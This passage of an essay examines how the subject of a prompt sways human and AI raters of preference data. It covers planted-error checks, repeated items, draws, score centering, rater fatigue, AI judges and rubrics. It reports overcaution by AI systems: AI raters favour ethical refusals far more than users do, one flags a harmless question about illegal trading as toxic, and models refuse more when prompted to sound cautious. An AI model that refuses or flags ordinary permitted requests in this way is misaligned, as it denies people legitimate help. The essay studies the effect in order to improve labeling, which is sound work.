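Planted errors can show whether raters read as carefully on one subject as on another. Hosking and colleagues used an obvious error, sometimes showing raters a response that the model had written for an unrelated request next to one that fit. Raters scored the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention.

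Annotators also marked more factual errors and contradictions in the misplaced response, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. One glaring fault apparently lowered their opinion of everything else. An upsetting request might have the same effect, but the study didn't test that.

Subtler errors were much harder to spot. In responses written to sound confident, Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 24.6%, while ordinary raters reported them in 2.2%. In responses written to sound cautious, the figures were 12.5% and 7.1%. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only a few dozen responses of each kind themselves, but raters clearly missed more errors when the response sounded confident.

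Those errors arose naturally, so nobody knew in advance how serious they were. In the proposed version, the developer would insert the same small error into matched responses on neutral and distressing subjects. A wrong sum or a weekday that doesn't match its date would work well. A misspelled name would be unsuitable because misspelling the dead brother's name is much worse than misspelling the boiler's brand.

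Raters would then score the response and say whether they had noticed an error. Suppose a wrong sum lowers the landlord letter's score by 12 points and the driver letter's by 4. If raters notice the error less often in the driver letter, they are probably skimming, as Dana does. If they notice it equally often, they are reading carefully but giving accuracy less weight when the subject is a death, which may be reasonable. If raters catch 90% of errors on neutral subjects and 80% on distressing ones, about 196 independent ratings for each kind of subject would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

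### Repeats, random order and "no preference"

Ghafouri and colleagues match each check to the problem it can reveal. Repeating an item in a later session can expose non-attitudes, and rewording it can expose preferences that people construct on the spot. Randomizing the order can expose raters who do just enough to get by. It takes several related items or interviews to find raters who consistently understand "helpful" differently from one another.

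Preference datasets still rarely ask raters to judge the same responses twice, though small studies have done so. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset. These repeats are useful for comparing raters' consistency across prompt subjects. If raters match their own earlier choices 80% of the time on neutral prompts but only 65% on distressing ones, a narrower gap between responses on distressing prompts may come from noise rather than a change in raters' preferences.

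Randomizing the order of items is already common. The developer should also record which prompt each rater saw just before each item, because a prompt about a death may affect the rater's scores on the next item.

A "no preference" option spares raters a forced choice, but how often they use it can depend on the prompt. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. Draws were about a third more likely on questions that an AI model rated as very easy or highly objective. They had little to do with how close the two models were in overall strength. Ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings improved prediction accuracy by a relative 1% to 3%.

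So a higher rate of "no preference" on distressing prompts wouldn't prove that the responses were equally good, but scores can help interpret it. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, readers who declared a tie had scored the two responses 3.3 points apart on average, compared with 41.7 points when they picked a winner, so they seem to have used the option sensibly. A form could also distinguish between "equally good", "equally bad", "I can't judge this" and "the model shouldn't have written either", which is the option Ruth would choose.

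### Turning the results into training data

The simplest correction is to center the scores by subtracting each prompt's average from the scores of its responses. In the crossed table, the neutral scores become +10 and −10 and the distressing ones become +15 and −15. This removes the topic effect and preserves the gap between the responses to each prompt. It works only if raters score a similar range of responses to every prompt. If they scored only the careful letter to the driver, its centered score would be 0 however good it was.

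A developer with only one rating per prompt could instead add back the estimated topic effect. Adding 25 points to every distressing score gives 85 for careful responses and 55 for careless ones. This keeps the differences between prompts on the same subject, so a request that got only bad responses still has low scores. But if the letters about deaths really were worse, the added points would hide the difference in quality. The word-for-word matches are a safer guide. If an identical answer scores 15 points lower after a death, the developer should add 15 points instead of 25.

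Centering doesn't remove the interaction, so the developer has to decide whether to keep it. If raters catch planted errors equally well on both kinds of subject, and the wider gap remains when the question changes, there is little reason to remove it. If the gap depends heavily on the wording, the question probably needs revising. A split ballot can't show which wording is better on its own, but planted errors can help, because a wording that leads raters to catch more of them has at least one clear advantage.

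The developer could give raters' answers about whether the model should help to the people who write the model's policy, and keep those answers out of the reward model's training data. If the policy then allows letters like the woman's, raters can judge the drafts on the assumption that the model should write one. The developer would consider Ruth's objection when setting the policy, but her objection wouldn't also train the reward model to favor stock phrases.

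### Cost, fatigue and artificial examples

A one-off study would be fairly cheap. Broukhim and colleagues paid raters $12 an hour, and reading and scoring a pair of responses took 79 seconds on average, or about 26 cents. At that rate, nine raters for each of 40 prompts would cost about $95, not counting fees or the work of writing the material. But using nine raters for every routine label would cost nine times as much as using one. Detailed questions also add to the cost. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence for checking a pair of responses for errors and 30 pence for scoring it overall.

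Fatigue is harder to judge. Broukhim and colleagues think that sessions of up to an hour are practical, but their raters saw no distressing material, which a crossed study has to include. Eckman and colleagues warn in a course that violent and abusive content causes labelers well-documented psychological harm, and that labelers often get no mental health support. Raters should be free to skip such prompts. But if the most upset raters skip them, the topic effect will look smaller than it is, so the developer needs to record which raters skip which prompts.

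Matched responses can also be artificial. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound cautious, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, so changing the tone also changed how often the models answered. A separate group of raters also found responses in simpler language less assertive. Before the main study, a similar group should check that the "careful" responses seem equally careful on every subject. Even then, prewritten answers to single messages may not resemble what a model writes in a long conversation.

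The biggest doubt is whether any of this would improve a trained model, which Ghafouri and colleagues leave open. Accuracy, the usual measure of reward models, might not reveal an improvement, since it barely fell when Wu reversed a tenth of the training labels.

The harm from wrong labels depends heavily on which pairs they affect. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels on the pairs with the smallest score gaps, the gap between preferred and rejected responses almost disappeared, but reversing the same number on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. A reaction to the subject is most likely to change a rater's choice when two responses are close, so it could do more harm than its frequency suggests.

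Wu also had reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A model trained with half the labels reversed did no better than picking at random, although the scores it gave its selections kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. A developer should therefore test new labels by looking at the responses that the reward model selects, not only at its accuracy or scores. Wu scored the selected responses with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels, so any reactions to the subject in those labels would also affect its scores. People who see the selected responses for the first time would be better judges, particularly if some of the candidates contain planted errors.

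### Would AI raters avoid the problem?

AI raters don't get tired, and a developer can have one judge each item without any memory of the last. That makes a crossed design with thousands of prompts practical. But AI raters can also react to the prompt, as most did in the experiment on motives. *OR-Bench* (2024) reports that some AI raters gave the label "toxic" to a question about which stock-trading methods are illegal, apparently because of the word "illegal".

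*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared the votes of Chatbot Arena users with the choices of two AI raters, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on 49,938 pairs of responses. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama 3 70B. AI raters declare fewer ties, which inflates the win rates, but the ratio of wins to losses shows the same pattern, at 0.16 for users, 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for Llama 3 70B. For refusals on technical grounds, such as lacking current data, the ratios were much closer, at 0.35 for users, 0.45 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama 3 70B.

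Pasch attributes the difference to safety training and doesn't say who is right. Another explanation is that Arena users vote on answers to their own questions, and few people like being refused. Ruth, who is judging a stranger's request, might side with the AI raters. The comparison also has no matched subjects, so it can't separate the effect of the refusals from the effect of the requests that prompted them.

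Wording also affects AI raters. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested AI annotation for business strategy research and found that restructuring an instruction's clauses without changing its meaning moved results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference. The largest shift exceeds the 21-point gap in Rugg's survey.

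More encouragingly, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter*, published in October 2026, found that AI raters deviated from human answers by only 0.11 points on average on a scale from 1 to 7. But changing the rating scale alone could shift their bias by up to 0.93 points. When the raters classified items instead, more detailed prompts reduced their leniency by 28.9 percentage points and changing the model reduced it by up to 56.1, though accuracy rarely changed much. These shifts matter most for labels with a cutoff, such as safety labels.

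AI raters may be more useful for deciding where to spend human effort. Broukhim and colleagues found that people agreed with each other more when an AI rater scored two responses far apart. They propose using two human raters for such pairs instead of the three used for the rest, which would cut the cost of labeling them by about a third. However, they had excluded refusals and upsetting subjects. If an AI rater strongly favored refusals, it would score those pairs far apart, and fewer people would check the prompts on which its judgment is most doubtful.

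### Would a written rubric help?

A rubric lists what a good response should contain, so raters are less likely to judge by their general reaction to the subject. For the letter to the driver, raters might check whether the draft says who the brother was and leaves space for the woman's own request. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared human votes with two automated methods, one that checked each response against a list of relevant facts and one that used GPT-4.1 to choose the better response overall. The checklist method gave the opposite winner from the human vote 817 times, and the GPT-4.1 method did so 1,102 times.

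Most of that advantage comes from ties, which GPT-4.1 almost never declared. When both the human and the method picked a winner, the checklist disagreed with the human about 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 32%. A good letter to the driver also depends on more than facts.

A detailed rubric can raise or lower scores without changing their order. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), one AI rater gave the same answers an average of 6.6 with a rubric and 7.04 with a minimal prompt, while another AI rater, JudgeLM, hardly changed. Human raters may also judge differently when they fill in a checklist than when they answer a general question, as they did with the invented dress codes and meal policies.

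Whoever writes the rubric has to read the prompt first, and can react to its subject too. Ruth might add that a good response declines to draft the letter. At least her objection would then be in writing, and the developer could accept or reject it before anyone scored a response.
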